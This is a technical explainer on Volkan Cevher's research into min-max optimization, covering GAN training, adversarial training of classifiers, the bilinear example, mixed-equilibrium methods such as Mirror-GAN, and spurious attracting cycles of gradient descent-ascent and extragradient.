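# Volkan Cevher's research on min-max optimization and its limits for adversarial learning

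## What is a min-max problem, and why is it harder than minimization?

Min-max optimization concerns problems in which two players choose the inputs of one function and have opposite aims. The first player chooses x to make the value Φ(x, y) small, and the second chooses y to make it large:

min over x, max over y, of Φ(x, y).

Min-max problems have long been studied in game theory, constrained optimization and robust control. Machine learning researchers took them up in the 2010s with two methods for training neural networks. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) learn to produce realistic samples, such as images, and adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool.

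Volkan Cevher leads the Laboratory for Information and Inference Systems (LIONS) at EPFL in Lausanne, Switzerland, and became a full professor there in 2026, according to EPFL's *Two STI professors promoted* (2026). He won a Google Faculty Research Award for 2018 with his proposal *A Convex Optimization Perspective for GANs*. According to EcoCloud, a research centre at EPFL, he aimed to address known problems in GAN training, including non-convergence and mode collapse (when a generator produces only a few kinds of sample), and to look for equilibria in mixed strategies, here meaning probability distributions over networks.

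### Two problems from machine learning

A GAN consists of two networks. The generator h_x, with weights x, turns random noise ω into a sample h_x(ω). The discriminator d_y, with weights y, gives each sample a score, and training pushes its scores up on real data and down on generated samples. In the version that Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou proposed in *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), the problem is

min over x, max over y, of E[d_y(a)] − E[d_y(h_x(ω))],

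where a is a random data point and E denotes an average. The discriminator has to be 1-Lipschitz: if its input moves by some distance, its score may change by at most that distance. Without this limit the second player could widen the gap forever just by multiplying all scores by a larger number.

If the discriminator could be any 1-Lipschitz function, the inner maximum would equal the Wasserstein-1 or "earth mover's" distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn the generated distribution into the real one. The original GAN objective used logarithms of the discriminator's output, and training the generator against an ideal discriminator amounts to minimizing the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead. Arjovsky and colleagues compared the two measures using distributions on two parallel line segments that lie |θ| apart. The earth mover's distance is |θ|, which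 decreases steadily as θ approaches the correct value of zero. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 for every θ except zero, so its gradient doesn't show the generator which way to move.

Real discriminators are networks of limited size, so the equality with the earth mover's distance holds only approximately. To keep the discriminator Lipschitz, Arjovsky and colleagues clamped each of its weights to the range from −0.01 to 0.01 after every update, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to enforce the constraint. They took five discriminator steps for each generator step to keep the inner maximization reasonably close to solved.

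Adversarial training starts from the discovery that a change to an image too small for a person to notice can make a classifier err. Let h_x now be a classifier with weights x, let (aᵢ, bᵢ) be n training examples with their labels, and let L be the loss. In the notation of Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, the problem is

min over x of (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(h_x(aᵢ + δᵢ), bᵢ).

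The constraint means that no pixel may change by more than ε. The perturbations δ₁, …, δₙ together play the part of y.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues built a defence on this formula. For each batch of images, they attacked the current network with several steps of gradient ascent on δ, projecting back into the allowed box after each step. They then took a descent step on the weights using the perturbed images. No theory guaranteed that this would work, since the inner problem has many local maxima. But when they ran the ascent from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images, the maxima they reached had nearly the same loss. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

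The second player is much weaker here than in a GAN. Its task splits into a small, separate problem for each image, confined to a tiny box, and the training loop can solve these problems afresh for every batch. A GAN's discriminator is a whole network that keeps its weights from one step to the next, which gives the two players far more opportunity to keep reacting to each other's changes.

### What counts as a solution

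A saddle point is a pair (x*, y*) that neither player can improve by moving alone:

Φ(x*, y) ≤ Φ(x*, y*) ≤ Φ(x, y*) for all x and y.

Game theorists call a saddle point a pure Nash equilibrium, where "pure" means that each player makes a single choice. If the inequalities hold only for nearby x and y, the saddle point is local.

A critical point is a pair (x, y) at which both gradients, ∇xΦ and ∇yΦ, are zero. When x and y can vary freely, every saddle point of a differentiable Φ is critical, but not every critical point is a saddle point. The origin is a critical point of both x² − y² and y² − x², but it is a saddle point only of the first. In the second, each player can gain by moving away from the origin. An algorithm that stops where the gradients are zero may therefore not have found a saddle point.

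A saddle point may also fail to exist. Suppose one player picks x to minimize Φ = (x − y)² and the other picks y to maximize it, with both numbers between 0 and 1. The minimizer wants to match the maximizer, who wants to get away, so from any pair of choices at least one of them would rather move. The value also depends on who commits first, which it would not if there were a saddle point. When the minimizer commits first, the best choice is x = 1/2 and the value is 1/4. If the maximizer commits first, the minimizer copies that number and the value is 0.

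Much of the classical theory covers functions that are convex in the variables x and concave in the variables y, roughly a bowl in x and a dome in y. For these functions, every critical point is a saddle point. Neural networks give objectives with neither property, and this general case is called nonconvex-nonconcave.

### What minimization guarantees

Cevher (2021) notes in his EPFL lecture *Primal-dual optimization I* that minimization is the special case of a min-max problem in which Φ does not depend on y. Min-max problems are therefore at least as hard as minimization. Finding the global minimum of a nonconvex function is already NP-hard, even when the function is smooth, so a fair comparison has to use a weaker goal that minimization algorithms do achieve.

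The standard algorithm for training a network is stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step against a noisy estimate of the gradient:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − γₙ(∇f(xₙ) + noise).

In *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems*, Mertikopoulos, Hallak, Kavis and Cevher (2020) proved that the algorithm converges, with probability 1, to a connected set of critical points on which f is constant. They assumed that f is smooth, with a bounded gradient that does not change abruptly, and that the regions where f lies below a given level, or where its gradient is nearly zero, do not stretch to infinity. They also assumed that the noise averages to zero. If the noise has finite variance, the step size at iteration n may shrink like 1/nᵖ for any p above 1/2 and up to 1.

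The second result is that, again with probability 1, it avoids strict saddles. In minimization, a strict saddle is an unwanted critical point from which f still curves downward in some direction (its matrix of second derivatives has a negative eigenvalue). This differs from the saddle point of a min-max problem, which is the solution being sought. Avoiding strict saddles also requires noise in every direction, since otherwise an unlucky start could lead straight to the saddle. Together, the two results imply that the method typically converges to a local minimum.

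Both rest on the fact that f itself records progress. As the steps shrink, the algorithm follows the differential equation dx/dt = −∇f(x), along which

df/dt = −‖∇f(x)‖².

In minimization, the function's value falls along the path until the gradient is zero. The path cannot cycle, because returning to an earlier point would require the value to rise.

In a min-max problem the corresponding equation is dz/dt = V(z), with z = (x, y) and V = (−∇xΦ, ∇yΦ). This equation is the mean dynamics. Along its paths

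dΦ/dt = −‖∇xΦ‖² + ‖∇yΦ‖²,

which can be positive or negative. One player lowers Φ while the other raises it, and the value of the objective no longer tells anyone whether the pair is getting closer to a solution. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms*, took the two guarantees for stochastic gradient descent as their starting point and asked what remains of them in this setting.

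One could try to remove the second player by minimizing the worst case, f(x) = max over y of Φ(x, y). Adversarial training takes this approach, which requires the gradient of f. If only one y attains the maximum, the gradient is ∇xΦ at that y. If several do, a step based on ∇xΦ at one of them may not decrease f. In Cevher's example, Φ = xδ with δ between −1 and 1, so f(x) = |x|. At x = 0 every δ is a maximizer, and choosing δ = 1 gives a step to the left, away from the minimum. This refutes a corollary in the paper by Mądry and colleagues, the claim that any maximizer gives a descent direction as long as the gradient there is nonzero. Cevher adds that in practice the lack of descent does not seem to matter. For a GAN the more basic obstacle is that nobody can compute the inner maximum over all discriminators.

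### The bilinear example

The usual example of what goes wrong is Φ(x, y) = xy, where x and y are single numbers. Its only critical point is the origin, which is a saddle point. Φ is linear in each variable, and therefore convex in x and concave in y, so any failure here is not due to nonconvexity.

The function xy is also the objective of almost the smallest possible Wasserstein GAN. In this GAN, the data are numbers with mean m, the generator adds a shift s to noise with mean zero, and the discriminator is a line through the origin with slope w. The objective is then wm − ws = w(m − s). If we write x = s − m for the generator's error and y = −w, this becomes xy.

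Gradient descent-ascent, the most direct algorithm, moves x down its gradient and y up its gradient at the same time. With step size τ,

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − τyₖ and yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + τxₖ.

Expanding the squares shows that x² + y², the squared distance to the solution, grows by a factor of 1 + τ² at every step. With τ = 0.1, the algorithm moves from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1), then to (0.99, 0.2), and keeps circling the origin as it drifts outward. The squared distance grows by a factor of 1.01 per step, so after 100 steps the distance has risen from 1 to about 1.64.

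The mean dynamics are dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x, whose solutions circle the origin without ever getting closer to it. In GAN terms, the discriminator's slope is steepest when the generator's error reaches zero, so the generator overshoots the solution. Gradient descent-ascent moves away from the origin because each step follows a straight line tangent to the circle and ends outside it.

Extragradient corrects this with a second gradient. It takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the trial point, and then applies that gradient from the original point:

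z⁺ = zₖ + τV(zₖ), then zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + τV(z⁺).

From (1, 0), the trial point is (1, 0.1), where V = (−0.1, 1). Taking the step from (1, 0) with this V leads to (0.99, 0.1), slightly inside the circle. Each step now multiplies the squared distance by (1 − τ²)² + τ² = 1 − τ² + τ⁴, or 0.9901, so after 100 steps the distance is about 0.61.

| Starting at distance 1 | Factor on squared distance, τ = 0.1 | Distance after 100 steps of 0.1 | Distance after 1,000 steps of 0.01 |
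|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent-ascent | 1.01 | 1.64 | 1.05 |
| Extragradient | 0.9901 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Mean dynamics over the same time | none (exact circle) | 1 | 1 |

Tuning the step sizes in the ordinary way does not make gradient descent-ascent converge. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, write one step as a matrix acting on (x, y). With step size α for x and β for y, its determinant is 1 + αβ, which is at least 1 if neither step size is negative. The update therefore cannot shrink areas, so it cannot bring a whole neighbourhood of starting points to the origin. Updating x first and then using the new x to update y stops the outward drift, but the pair keeps circling. Averaging all the points visited helps on convex-concave problems with bounded gradients, but it is of little use for GANs because averaging many networks'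 weights generally does not produce a sensible network.

Extragradient looked like the cure because it removed the defect that the example exposed, needed only gradients, and let its final point serve as the answer without averaging. It also had a principled justification as an approximation to the proximal point method, which uses the gradient at the point where the step will land. On xy, each proximal point step divides the squared distance to the solution by 1.01, but finding the landing point requires solving an equation. Extragradient estimates that point with a trial step and shrinks the distance almost as much. It computes two gradients per step, and "optimistic" variants save one of them by reusing the previous trial gradient. Because GAN training was notoriously unstable and gradient descent-ascent cycled on the simplest problem of the same type, many researchers designed and justified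 new GAN algorithms by their behaviour on bilinear games.

Shugart and Altschuler showed that plain gradient descent-ascent also converges on xy if some of its steps go backward. In one step, x uses a step size of h and y uses −h, and in the next the signs swap. The two steps cancel to first order, and together they multiply both coordinates by 1 − h². With h = 0.1, the distance after 100 steps is again about 0.61, with half as many gradients as extragradient uses. A modified schedule extends the result to convex-concave problems in general.

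There were reasons for caution about the bilinear example even before anyone looked at neural networks. Hsieh and colleagues point out that with noisy gradients, extragradient may not converge on bilinear problems without further devices, such as variance reduction or specially chosen step sizes. A deeper weakness is that extragradient's advantage shrinks with the step size. In the last column of the table, where the steps are ten times smaller over the same total time, extragradient ends at 0.95 and gradient descent-ascent at 1.05, both close to the circle of the mean dynamics. The gap between the two methods comes entirely from the τ² term, which decides the outcome on xy because the circles there neither attract nor repel. A small change to the objective is enough to produce a cycle that traps extragradient as well.

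## Can GANs be trained by searching over distributions of networks?

Besides changing the algorithm, another response to cycling is to change what the players choose. In *Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Hsieh, Liu and Cevher (2018) proposed that each player in a GAN choose a probability distribution over networks instead of a single network. The final version appeared in 2019 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The GAN problem over distributions is convex-concave for any networks, and a method from the theory of finite games solves it at a known rate. But the program they tested keeps only one network per player, and the proof does not extend to it.

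### Mixed strategies

Matching pennies is about the smallest game that shows what distributions add. Each player shows heads or tails. The minimizer pays 1 if the coins match and receives 1 if they don't. Whatever they show, one of them would rather have shown the other side, so there is no pure equilibrium. Now let the minimizer show heads with probability p and the maximizer with probability q. The expected payment is

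(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

At p = q = 1/2 the payment is zero, and neither player can change it alone, so the pair is a mixed Nash equilibrium. With x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1, the payment becomes xy, as in the earlier bilinear example, with x and y between −1 and 1.

A GAN's generator can easily play a mixed strategy by picking a network at random from a distribution and using it to produce a sample. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) showed that games like rock-paper-scissors can be turned into small GANs with no pure equilibrium. They proved that a mixture of a moderate number of generators comes close to an equilibrium, and proposed MIX+GAN, a heuristic for training such mixtures. They also showed that a generator can fool every discriminator of limited size while its distribution is still far from that of the real data.

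In *An Online Learning Approach to Generative Adversarial Networks*, Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2017) went further and proved convergence to a mixed equilibrium, with an error that shrinks like 1/√T after T rounds. Their proof allows any generator but only a one-layer discriminator. It also requires the generator to exactly minimize its total loss against all past discriminators in every round, which is a hard nonconvex problem. Hsieh and colleagues called the one-layer restriction unrealistic and set out to remove it.

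### Entropic mirror descent

Their starting point was entropic mirror descent, a standard method for games with finitely many choices. The player multiplies the probability zᵢ of each choice by a factor that depends on its loss bᵢ and a learning rate η, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

zᵢ′ = zᵢ exp(−ηbᵢ) / Σⱼ zⱼ exp(−ηbⱼ).

Suppose the minimizer in matching pennies starts at (0.5, 0.5) and the opponent shows heads. The losses are 1 for heads and −1 for tails. With η = 0.1, the products are 0.452 and 0.553, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about (0.45, 0.55).

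When both players update this way, their strategies do not converge unless they start at the equilibrium. They circle it and drift outward, much as gradient descent-ascent does on xy. The average of each player's strategies over all T rounds does converge, with an error of order T^(−1/2). A variant called mirror-prox adds the trial step of extragradient and computes losses against the opponent's trial strategy, which reduces the error of the averages to order 1/T.

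Averaging two distributions over networks means drawing from each half the time, so it makes sense even though averaging the networks' weights does not.

### Why the method carries over to GANs

Let μ be a distribution over the generator's weights x, and ν a distribution over the discriminator's weights y. The players now compete over the expected objective

F(μ, ν) = E[Φ(x, y)], with x drawn from μ and y from ν.

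The approach relies on F being linear in μ and in ν, whatever the shape of Φ. For a fixed ν, if μ is a mixture of 30% of one distribution and 70% of another, then F is the same mixture of its values at those two distributions. The problem becomes a matrix game like matching pennies, played on a table with a row for every possible generator, a column for every possible discriminator, and the values of Φ in the cells. This removes the nonconvexity but makes the table infinite.

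The update keeps its form, with densities in place of probabilities:

new density ∝ old density × exp(−ηh).

For the generator, h(x) is the expected loss of network x against the discriminator's current distribution. The discriminator's loss is −Φ averaged over the generator's distribution.

| Derivatives | Mirror descent | Mirror-prox |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | T^(−1/2) | 1/T |
| Noisy but unbiased | T^(−1/2) | T^(−1/2) |

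These rates from Hsieh and colleagues describe how fast the value of the averaged strategies approaches the equilibrium value. With exact derivatives, cutting the error tenfold takes mirror descent 100 times as many rounds and mirror-prox 10 times as many. Mirror-prox loses its better rate when training uses random batches of data, because they make the derivatives noisy.

The constants in the bound also matter, because one of them can be infinite. For mirror descent with exact derivatives, the bound is M√(D₀/T), where M limits the size of the losses and D₀ is the relative entropy, which measures how far the starting distributions are from the equilibrium. The proof covers only distributions whose density is positive almost everywhere, and an equilibrium need not have such a density. In the mixed equilibrium of the earlier game Φ = (x − y)², with both numbers between 0 and 1, the minimizer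 always plays 1/2 and the maximizer plays 0 or 1 with equal probability. These distributions put all their probability on single points, so D₀ is infinite for any starting density and the bound gives no guarantee.

A more spread-out equilibrium gives a finite D₀, but for neural networks it can be huge. Suppose the players have a million weights between them, each weight starts uniformly distributed over some range, and the equilibrium confines each weight to a tenth of its range. Then D₀ is about 2.3 million, and reducing the bound to M/10 takes 230 million rounds, each of which updates two entire distributions.

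A mixed equilibrium also has to exist. A theorem Irving Glicksberg published in 1952 guarantees one if the objective is continuous and both sets of weights are closed and bounded. *Large deviations for interacting particle dynamics for finding mixed equilibria* (2022) points out that there is no such guarantee for continuous games in general.

### From the theorem to a program

No computer can store a density over millions of weights, so Hsieh and colleagues replaced the densities with samples. If the generator starts from a uniform distribution and η = 1, its density after several rounds is proportional to exp(−h), where h is now the total loss against all past discriminator distributions. Batches of data and a few sampled networks give an estimate of the gradient of h. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics then draws new networks from this density:

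zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − γ∇h(zₖ) + √(2γ) ε ξₖ,

where γ is the step size and ξₖ is fresh Gaussian noise. Without the last term this is gradient descent. With ε = 1 and small steps, a long enough run visits each region about as often as the density prescribes, although "long enough" can be very long if h has several deep valleys.

This program takes a lot of computation because it has no stored density to update and must work from the total loss against every earlier opponent. In round t, each player needs gradients against t stored sets of networks, so the computation for T rounds grows like T². A run of 100,000 rounds needs about 5 billion comparisons with stored sets, while ordinary training needs 100,000.

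To avoid this, they replaced each distribution with its mean and called the result Mirror-GAN. Each player keeps one network, takes K Langevin steps against the opponent's current network, and averages the weights along the way. A second version, Mirror-Prox-GAN, adds the trial step. They described the shortcut as a heuristic and cited earlier work in which averaging the weights along a Langevin run had worked well for deep networks.

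| | Exact mirror descent | Langevin sampling | Mirror-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player keeps | a full distribution | samples from every round | one network |
| Opponents in each update | the current one | all past ones | the current one |
| Cost of T rounds | not computable | grows like T² | grows like T |
| Does the theorem apply? | yes | only if the sampling is accurate | no |

The mean of a distribution can be a poor substitute for the distribution itself. In the (x − y)² game, the maximizer's equilibrium strategy is to play 0 or 1 with equal probability. The mean of that strategy is 1/2, which is the maximizer's worst choice against a minimizer who plays 1/2.

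With the published settings, Mirror-GAN is also much closer to ordinary training than its derivation suggests, so the convergence theorem doesn't explain why it worked. The schedule sets K = 1 for roughly the first 69,000 of the 100,000 iterations and K = 2 for the rest. When K = 1, the two averaging steps (each with a factor of 0.9) move a player by 0.81 times a single noisy gradient step. This is gradient descent-ascent with a slightly smaller step size and added noise, and on xy it would spiral outward. The largest experiment also used an ε of one millionth, so even the noise almost vanished.

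### The experiments

Hsieh and colleagues ran every method for up to 100,000 iterations, each using one batch of data. The synthetic tests trained small networks to reproduce points in the plane, drawn from mixtures of 8 or 25 Gaussians or from a spiral called the Swiss roll. The baselines were plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, a popular method that adapts its step size to each weight. On the 25 Gaussians, SGD did poorly. Adam found the clusters but placed them slightly off and made them too narrow, while both new methods matched the clusters' positions and widths more closely. Hsieh and colleagues credited the noise with pushing the networks, early in training, out of bad regions where SGD tended to get stuck.

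On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, all methods did about equally well, and the researchers concluded that the dataset was too easy to reveal differences between them. The hardest test used the bedroom photographs from LSUN, a large image dataset. The researchers compared Mirror-GAN with Adam and RMSProp, another adaptive method, and gave Mirror-GAN the same kind of adaptive step sizes as RMSProp. Training with Adam produced recognizable bedrooms early on, but the images had little variety by iteration 80,000 and were only noise at the end. RMSProp and Mirror-GAN both produced reasonable images, though some of RMSProp's were blurry.

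They judged all of this by eye and reported no numerical scores, because recent studies had suggested that the usual metrics for GANs might be flawed. That concern was fair for photographs but is less convincing for the Gaussian mixtures, where the true distribution is known and one can count the clusters and measure their widths. In the bedroom test, Mirror-GAN outlasted Adam with one set of hyperparameters. The evidence for its advantage over RMSProp, its closest relative in that test, consists of a few blurry pictures.

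The group also applied Langevin dynamics to robust reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act while an adversary disturbs it. EPFL's *Ya Ping Hsieh* lists a 2020 paper on this by Parameswaran, Huang, Hsieh and colleagues. EPFL's *PhD Defense of Ya-Ping Hsieh* (2020) described the results as state of the art. In *Convergence without Convexity*, a thesis supervised by Cevher, Hsieh (2020) more modestly reported "promising empirical performance" on both GANs and robust reinforcement learning.

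### Later work on mixed equilibria

Later researchers tried to prove convergence for methods that a computer can run. Domingo-Enrich, Jelassi and colleagues argued in *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games* (2020) that mirror descent does not scale to high dimensions. They represented each mixed strategy as a set of particles, each a network with its own share of the probability, and trained mixtures of GANs this way. Much of the theory since then concerns the limit of infinitely many particles, where each particle follows its gradient against the opponent's whole population, with added noise. The noise in effect adds an entropy term to the objective, which rewards both players for spreading out their probability. Under mild conditions, the game then has exactly one mixed equilibrium, with a positive density, which removes the problem of probability concentrated on single points.

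Several results guarantee convergence when the dynamics start near the equilibrium. Wang and Chizat (2022), in *An Exponentially Converging Particle Method for the Mixed Nash Equilibrium*, proved this for a particle method without the entropy term, which converges exponentially fast to the exact equilibrium. *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent-ascent and associated particle system* (2026) proved local exponential convergence for the noisy dynamics. An and Wang (2026), in *Local Algebraic Stability of Wasserstein Gradient Descent-Ascent and Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, extended local convergence to unbounded domains where the equilibrium has heavy tails, though at a slower, polynomial rate.

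From an arbitrary start, the noisy dynamics can fail. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien (2026), in *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow*, settled this open problem in April 2026 with the objective

Φ(x, y) = αxy − x²/2 + x⁴/12 + y²/2 − y⁴/12.

The first term makes the players circle each other. The remaining terms push each player away from zero when it is close and pull it back when it is far, so without noise every path that doesn't start at the origin ends up on a single closed orbit. For large α, this orbit is nearly a circle of radius 2. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien proved that if α is large, the noise is small and both populations start bunched together near the orbit, they follow it forever. Averaged over each lap, the forces within a population squeeze it together faster than the noise spreads it. The two populations stay tightly bunched and cycle much like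 two single players.

This does not contradict the theorem about mirror descent. Exact mirror descent rescales the density everywhere at once, so it can move probability directly from one network to a completely different one, whereas particles that follow gradients have to get there in small steps. *Flows of probability measures for mean-field optimization problems*, a Heriot-Watt University thesis, studied a continuous-time version of this rescaling and proved that it converges exponentially fast for convex-concave games with an entropy term.

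Particle dynamics can also converge globally if they are modified, for example by letting one player learn much faster than the other. *Symmetric Mean-field Langevin Dynamics for Distributional Minimax Problems* (2023) instead used averaged gradients, and *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2025) proved exponential convergence with all players learning at the same speed. *On the Convergence of Min-Max Langevin Dynamics and Algorithm* (2024) obtained exponential convergence for the unmodified dynamics by assuming that Φ itself is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, which rules out neural networks.

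Meanwhile, diffusion models overtook GANs in image generation in the early 2020s. These models learn to remove noise from an image step by step, and they train by ordinary minimization. Discriminators are still used as parts of larger systems, for example in training the image compressors that many diffusion models rely on. Theorists also still use GANs as a standard example. In October 2026, An and Wang listed them as a motivation for studying min-max games, along with multi-agent reinforcement learning and distributionally robust learning.

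## Where do min-max algorithms end up?

Ordinary GAN training keeps one network per player and updates it with gradient steps. In *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms* (ICML 2021), Ya-Ping Hsieh, Panayotis Mertikopoulos and Volkan Cevher proved that with shrinking steps, gradient descent-ascent, extragradient and many other algorithms all end up following the same mean dynamics. Those dynamics can lead them to a spurious attractor, such as a cycle that draws in everything nearby but contains no critical point. The paper's examples have only two variables, and nobody has yet shown that a full-size GAN contains such a cycle.

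### One template for many algorithms

Every method the paper covers can be written as

Zₙ₊₁ = Zₙ + γₙ[V(Zₙ) + Wₙ],

where Z is the pair (x, y), γₙ is the step size and Wₙ is an error. Part of the error is random and averages to zero, like the noise from using a batch of data. The rest, bₙ, is systematic.

Extragradient fits because it applies the gradient from the trial point Z⁺ instead of the one at Zₙ. Its systematic error is the difference between the two. Suppose that V changes by at most L per unit of distance and is never longer than M. Without noise, the trial point lies γₙ‖V(Zₙ)‖ away, so

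‖bₙ‖ = ‖V(Z⁺) − V(Zₙ)‖ ≤ Lγₙ‖V(Zₙ)‖ ≤ LMγₙ.

With step size γₙ, the error from the trial step moves the iterate by at most LMγₙ², while the mean dynamics move it by an amount of order γₙ. If γₙ = 1/n, the sum of the γₙ is infinite but the sum of the γₙ² is finite. The algorithm can therefore travel any distance along the mean dynamics, while the total error from the trial steps stays bounded.

That push made extragradient converge on the bilinear game xy. With steps of 1/n, the push shrinks too quickly, so the distance to the solution falls from 1 and levels off at about 0.74.

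| Method | Gradient used | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent-ascent | at the current point | none |
| Proximal point | at the point where the step lands | order γₙ |
| Extragradient | at a trial point | order γₙ |
| Optimistic gradient | at a trial point found with the previous trial gradient | order γₙ |
| Zeroth-order (Kiefer-Wolfowitz) | estimated from a value of Φ at distance δₙ | order δₙ |

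Alternating versions, which update x before y, add another error of order γₙ. The zeroth-order method needs no gradients, but its noise grows as δₙ shrinks, so γₙ and δₙ have to be balanced. The paper suggests γₙ = 1/n and δₙ = 1/n^(1/3).

### What the iterates converge to

Hsieh and colleagues assumed that Φ and V are Lipschitz, that the gradient noise averages to zero and has finite variance, and that V does not point outward far from the origin. The step sizes may shrink as fast as 1/n or almost as slowly as 1/√n. The variables must be free to take any value, so the analysis does not cover adversarial training with perturbations confined to a box around each image, or the original Wasserstein GAN, which clamps its weights. It also does not cover methods that sample from mixed strategies, such as the group's 2019 method.

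Under these assumptions, the gap between the iterates and a true path of the mean dynamics, measured over a stretch of any fixed length, goes to zero as the algorithm runs. So, with probability 1, the iterates converge to an internally chain-transitive set. Inside such a set, one can get from any point to any other by following the mean dynamics and making arbitrarily small jumps along the way. A single critical point qualifies, and so does a closed orbit. For xy, even a disc around the origin qualifies, because small jumps lead from one circular orbit to the next. In minimization, the only such sets are connected sets of critical points, which recovers the earlier guarantee for stochastic gradient descent.

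If an algorithm starts close enough to an attractor and takes small enough steps, it converges to that attractor with probability as close to 1 as desired. This is useful when the attractor is a solution, but an attractor can also be a cycle, and extragradient then converges to the cycle just as gradient descent-ascent does.

The third result is that the gradient-based methods avoid unstable critical points and unstable cycles with probability 1. The proof requires bounded noise with some component in every direction, and a slightly smoother V. The corresponding guarantees in minimization typically leave only local minima as possible outcomes, but in a min-max problem stable cycles also remain possible.

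### An attracting cycle in an almost bilinear game

The first example in the paper adds a small term to the bilinear game:

Φ(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4).

The mean dynamics are dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x + ε(y − y³). When we compute the change in the squared radius, the terms from xy cancel, leaving

d(x² + y²)/dt = 2ε(y² − y⁴).

For small ε, the path is nearly a circle of some radius r. Over one turn, y² averages r²/2 and y⁴ averages 3r⁴/8, so the squared radius changes at an average rate of

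εr²(1 − 3r²/4).

This is positive when r² is below 4/3 and negative when it is above, so paths from both inside and outside spiral onto a cycle of radius about 1.15.

The result about attractors then applies to all the methods in the table. (Polynomials are not Lipschitz over the whole plane, but one can change Φ far from the cycle without affecting the cycle.) Taking five y steps for each x step, as in Wasserstein GAN training, squeezes the cycle into an ellipse but does not remove it.

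A constant step size τ shifts the cycle. Extragradient adds an inward pull of τr² to the average rate, which moves the cycle to r² = (4/3)(1 − τ/ε) to first order. Gradient descent-ascent adds an outward push of the same size, which moves the cycle to r² = (4/3)(1 + τ/ε), also to first order.

| Step size τ, with ε = 0.1 | r² for gradient descent-ascent | r² for extragradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
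| 0.01 | 1.47 | 1.20 |
| 0.001 | 1.35 | 1.32 |

So extragradient escapes the cycle only if its step size exceeds roughly ε. It then converges to the origin, which is not a solution either.

The origin is the game's only critical point. With x = 0, the objective has a local minimum at y = 0, so the maximizer can gain by moving either way. The game has no saddle point for an algorithm to find, and its value is ε/4 if the minimizer commits first and 0 if the maximizer does. The example still shows that extragradient's success on xy depends on a special feature of that game, and that moving away from an unstable point need not lead anywhere useful.

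### A stable point that algorithms miss

The second example does contain a point worth finding:

Φ(x, y) = x(y − 0.45) + φ(x) − φ(y), with φ(z) = z²/4 − z⁴/2 + z⁶/6.

Its only critical point is near (0.08, 0.4), and the mean dynamics converge to it from close by. But farther out there is also an attracting cycle. On the circle x² + y² = 1.3 the dynamics point outward everywhere, and on x² + y² = 4 they point inward, so a path that enters the ring between them can never leave. Since the ring contains no critical point, the Poincaré-Bendixson theorem implies that it contains a closed orbit. (The paper's proof uses a narrower ring, with x² + y² between 4/3 and 2, which does not quite work because the dynamics leave it at (1, 1).)

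An unstable cycle lies between the stable critical point and the outer cycle. Paths that start outside the unstable cycle move away from the critical point, which is why Hsieh and colleagues call this solution "forsaken". An algorithm that starts inside the unstable cycle can still reach the point if its steps and noise are small, but substantial noise is likely to push it outside.

The critical point that the paper treats as a desirable solution is not a saddle point in the usual sense. The second derivative of Φ in y is about +0.37 there, so the maximizer is at a local minimum and could gain by moving alone. The point is stable only because the minimizer reacts. It is a local solution if the maximizer commits first, but in a min-max problem the minimizer commits first.

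### Other methods on the two games

Hsieh and colleagues also tested methods and settings that their theorems do not cover. With a constant step size of 0.01, both gradient descent-ascent and extragradient stayed around the attracting cycles in both games. Averaging all the points visited is the usual remedy in convex-concave problems, but here the average could converge to a non-critical point.

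They also tried three second-order methods, which use information about how the gradients change. Consensus optimization adds a pull towards points with small gradients, symplectic gradient adjustment corrects for rotation, and competitive gradient descent repeatedly solves a bilinear approximation of the game. All three ended up on spurious cycles in the second game. Only consensus optimization escaped them in the first, where it converged to the origin. Gradients are small near both minima and maxima, so a method with a strong pull towards small gradients does not distinguish min-max problems from max-min problems.

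Adam and its extragradient variant, run with default settings, cycled less in the first game but also converged to the origin. Neither found the stable point in the second game. These runs show that several popular remedies can fail on two small problems, but not how often they fail on larger ones.

### Cycles in games that have a saddle point

Since neither game has a true saddle point, one might hope that the trouble disappears when one exists. Later examples rule this out.

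*On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (Letcher, 2020), written at about the same time, studied games in which each player has its own loss and only the interactions between players cancel out. One such game has a single critical point, which is a strict maximum of both losses. Any algorithm that never stops at strict maxima or non-critical points must therefore cycle or diverge in this game. In a modified game, the only critical point is a proper local equilibrium, but its region of attraction can be made arbitrarily small. Letcher also built a zero-sum game in which many methods cycle, including with small constant steps.

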